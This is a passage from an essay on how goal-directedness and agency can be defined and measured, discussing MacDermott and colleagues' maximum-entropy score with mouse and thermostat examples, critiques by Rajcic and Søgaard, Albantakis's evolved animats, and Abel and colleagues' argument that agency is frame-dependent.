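MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea about prediction into a numerical measure. It compares how well a system's decisions can be predicted under two assumptions: that the system pursues a particular goal, with whatever degree of competence fits best, and that it chooses at random. The more the first assumption improves prediction over the second, the more goal-directed the system is.

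A utility function U states how good each outcome is. For each average utility that a policy could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that achieves it, which avoids assuming anything about the system beyond how well it does. The score of the actual policy π is

MEG_U(π) = max E_π [ Σ_D ( log π′(D | what the system observes) − log(1/n_D) ) ]

Here D runs over the system's decisions, n_D is the number of options at each decision, E_π is the average over the system's actual behaviour, and the maximum is over the most-random policies π′. MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness.

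In one example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best-fitting prediction gives a move towards the cheese a probability of 0.8, so the average logarithm of the probability it assigns to the mouse's actual move is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. Predicting a random choice between the two options gives log ½ = −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the highest possible for one decision between two options.

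The thermostat that checks the room once an hour has the same structure, with cold and warm in place of left and right. If the room is cold at half the checks, and the utility function rewards heating it only when it is cold, the scores are as follows.

| Thermostat | Right decisions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Working | 100% | 0.69 |
| Unreliable | 80% | 0.19 |
| Stuck on | 50% | 0 |
| Wired backwards | 0% | 0.69 |

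The thermostat wired backwards scores as high as the working one because its behaviour is just as predictable from the utility function. MacDermott and colleagues defend this feature on the grounds that a system that always gets the worst result is no more likely to do so by accident than one that always gets the best. They add that anyone who dislikes the feature can make the score negative for systems that do worse than chance. The measure can therefore detect that the wiring has something to do with warmth, but it can't show that one way of connecting the wires is a mistake, which was the difficulty with standards of success.

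They prove that the score is never negative, that it is zero for any utility function the system cannot affect, and that multiplying the utility function by a constant or adding a constant to it doesn't change the score. The maximum grows with the number of decisions, so a thermostat watched for a day could score up to 24 × 0.69, or about 16.6.

All these scores are for one stated goal. If the utility function instead rewards the heater just for being on, the stuck thermostat scores 0.69 and the working one scores 0. When the goal is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues take the best score over a class of utility functions, which someone must choose. If the class includes a reward for being on, the two thermostats tie. The measure also doesn't exclude the tank of water, since one could treat its flow of heat as a decision. The tank would then score the same as a heater with the same behaviour,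 although Kenton and colleagues count neither as an agent.

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude from problems like these that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They imagine the mouse searching a grid that contains no cheese. Every way of moving is then equally good, so the measure can't distinguish a determined search from aimless wandering. This is the problem of the missing goal-object again, and part of the earlier reply still applies. The heater set to 40 °C on a cold night looked like a heater stuck at full power until the weather changed, and an experimenter can similarly put cheese in the grid and see what the mouse does. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves describe a method, proposed by Tom Everitt and colleagues for language models, that first estimates what a system can do and then measures how fully it uses that ability.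 Such a method might give a fair assessment of the patient who spills his water because his hand swings.

Their objection about detail is harder to answer. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, only the protein in it, or to stop being hungry, and it might want to eat the cheese now or keep it for later. We can test any two of these against each other, for example by separating the protein from the rest, but there is always a more detailed description of the goal that the tests so far haven't distinguished. Powers met the same problem with his display of four cursors.

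Rajcic and Søgaard also looked for goals inside machines. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two sorting tasks. They then trained another program to identify which task a network had learned from its weights, the numbers that determine what it computes. The program did no better than chance. They take this as evidence that systems can realise a goal in so many ways that no common trace of it exists, though they allow that the program may have been poorly suited to the job. The experiment seems weak evidence against a physical basis for goals. A network's weights determine everything it does, so unless the same network could do both tasks, its weights contained the information about which one it had learned. Running each network on examples could have revealed this.

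In their view, a measurement of goal-directedness describes how well a formal model fits a system, not an underlying property of the system. They don't reject such measures as practical tools, but suggest that researchers also simulate how goal-directed behaviour arises among several interacting agents, where the calculations MacDermott's method requires soon become unmanageable.

### Equal success with different wiring

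If a system's behaviour doesn't determine its goals, its internal workings might. *A Tale of Two Animats* (Albantakis, 2017) examines this possibility using artificial creatures, called animats, whose wiring is completely known. Each animat lived in a simulated world 16 units wide and 36 high, where blocks fell one at a time. It could move left or right, and its fitness depended on catching blocks of size 1 and avoiding blocks of size 3. Its brain had at most two sensors, two motors and four hidden elements, and started with no connections.

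Albantakis and her colleagues ran 50 separate populations through 60,000 generations of mutation and selection. In 13 of them, animats evolved that never made a mistake. If one assumes that such an animat tries to catch small blocks and avoid large ones, one can predict whether it will catch a block from the block's size alone. One can also predict each of the animat's movements from the logic of its elements, of which it has at most eight. Both of Dennett's stances therefore give fully reliable predictions.

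Six of the 13 perfect brains had elements that fed back to one another, while in the other seven signals ran only forward, from the sensors towards the motors. Albantakis compares one brain of each kind using integrated information theory, which assigns a system a quantity Φ. This is roughly the information about the system's own past and future states that is lost when the system is cut in two where the cut does the least damage. A brain with only forward connections has a Φ of zero, because some part of it is unaffected by the rest. On her account it is "just a set of elements performing a function", and any boundary an observer draws around it is arbitrary. The hidden elements of the brain with feedback constrain each other and so form a unit with its own boundary.

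She argues that a goal can matter to a system only if there is such a unit for it to matter to, which recalls Jonas's objection to the torpedo. But she doesn't claim that the integrated animat has goals of its own. Its unit has only two elements, which could at best make distinctions such as "same" and "different". She thinks intrinsic goals would require a very large number of mechanisms.

The experiment shows clearly that perfect success at a task reveals little about a system's internal structure, since animats of both kinds achieved it. It can't show that feedback makes the difference to having a goal, because that claim comes from the theory and not from the animats. The claim also has an odd consequence for the proportional heater, where signals run only forward, from the sensor to the element, and the loop closes through the air of the room. If anything there were a unit in Albantakis's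 sense, it would have to include the room. Still, her proposal makes goals depend on causal connections that a full set of equations would contain. If she were right, the equations of a system's insides would determine at least whether it could have a goal, even though its behaviour would not.

### Relative to a frame

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that facts about a system alone can't settle whether it is an agent. They start from a common account in which an agent has a boundary, originates its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They claim that each of these conditions depends on a choice that the system doesn't determine.

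- One can draw the boundary of a person holding a stick round the person alone or round both.
- Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which variables appear in the causal model, as Kenton and colleagues had accepted.
- One can describe almost anything as having a goal. A broken thermostat that always gives the output for 20 °C might be aiming to do that, and a rock might be aiming to roll downhill, or to convince everyone that it is a rock.
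- A thermostat is adaptive if any change of output counts, and not adaptive if only a change in its rule counts.

Together these choices make up a reference frame. On the third choice, Abel and colleagues cite the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Andrew Ng, who showed that a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour, as in the third reading of the switching thermostat.

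The word "frame" suggests a comparison with velocity, which is real even though it is relative. A passenger who walks forward at 1 metre per second in a train moving at 30 metres per second has a velocity of 1 relative to the train and 31 relative to the platform. Once the frame is specified, her velocity is a matter of fact. Adding 30 converts the first figure into the second, and whether she bumps into the guard is the same in both frames.

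Goals resemble speeds in some respects. Once someone has chosen the decision, the observations and the utility function, MacDermott's score is as definite as a speed. The first two readings of the switching thermostat convert into each other if "cold" and "warm" are swapped in both the belief and the goal, and on both readings the heater is on whenever its sensor reads "cold". No choice of frame will make the heater stuck at 1.9 kW respond to a cold spell, or make the rock behave differently when observers begin to doubt that it is a rock. Kenton's experiments and Powers's test reveal such facts about what a system would do, and these facts are enough to show that some ascriptions of goals fail in a given frame.

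The comparison with velocity fails in other respects. The third reading, with a reward of zero, is consistent with the thermostat's behaviour but predicts none of it, and no rule would recover the first reading from it. A description of the passenger from the platform loses no such information. A physical object such as a train also fixes the frame for velocity, while the frame for a goal includes a decision about which goals count as meaningful. Abel and colleagues call that choice arbitrary, although they mention usefulness for prediction, which is Dennett's criterion, as a possible way to make it. By that criterion, the rock's wish to convince people is a poor choice for almost any purpose. The goal "keep the room warm" is useful to somebody who has left a window open, but an engineer with the equation doesn't need it.

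Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and have not yet defined a reference frame mathematically. Physicists have had a rule for converting velocities between frames since Galileo. A similar rule for goals can't be stated without an exact definition of what a frame contains. Anyone proposing a rule that covered the zero reward would also have to explain how a description that predicts nothing can be equivalent to one that predicts a great deal.
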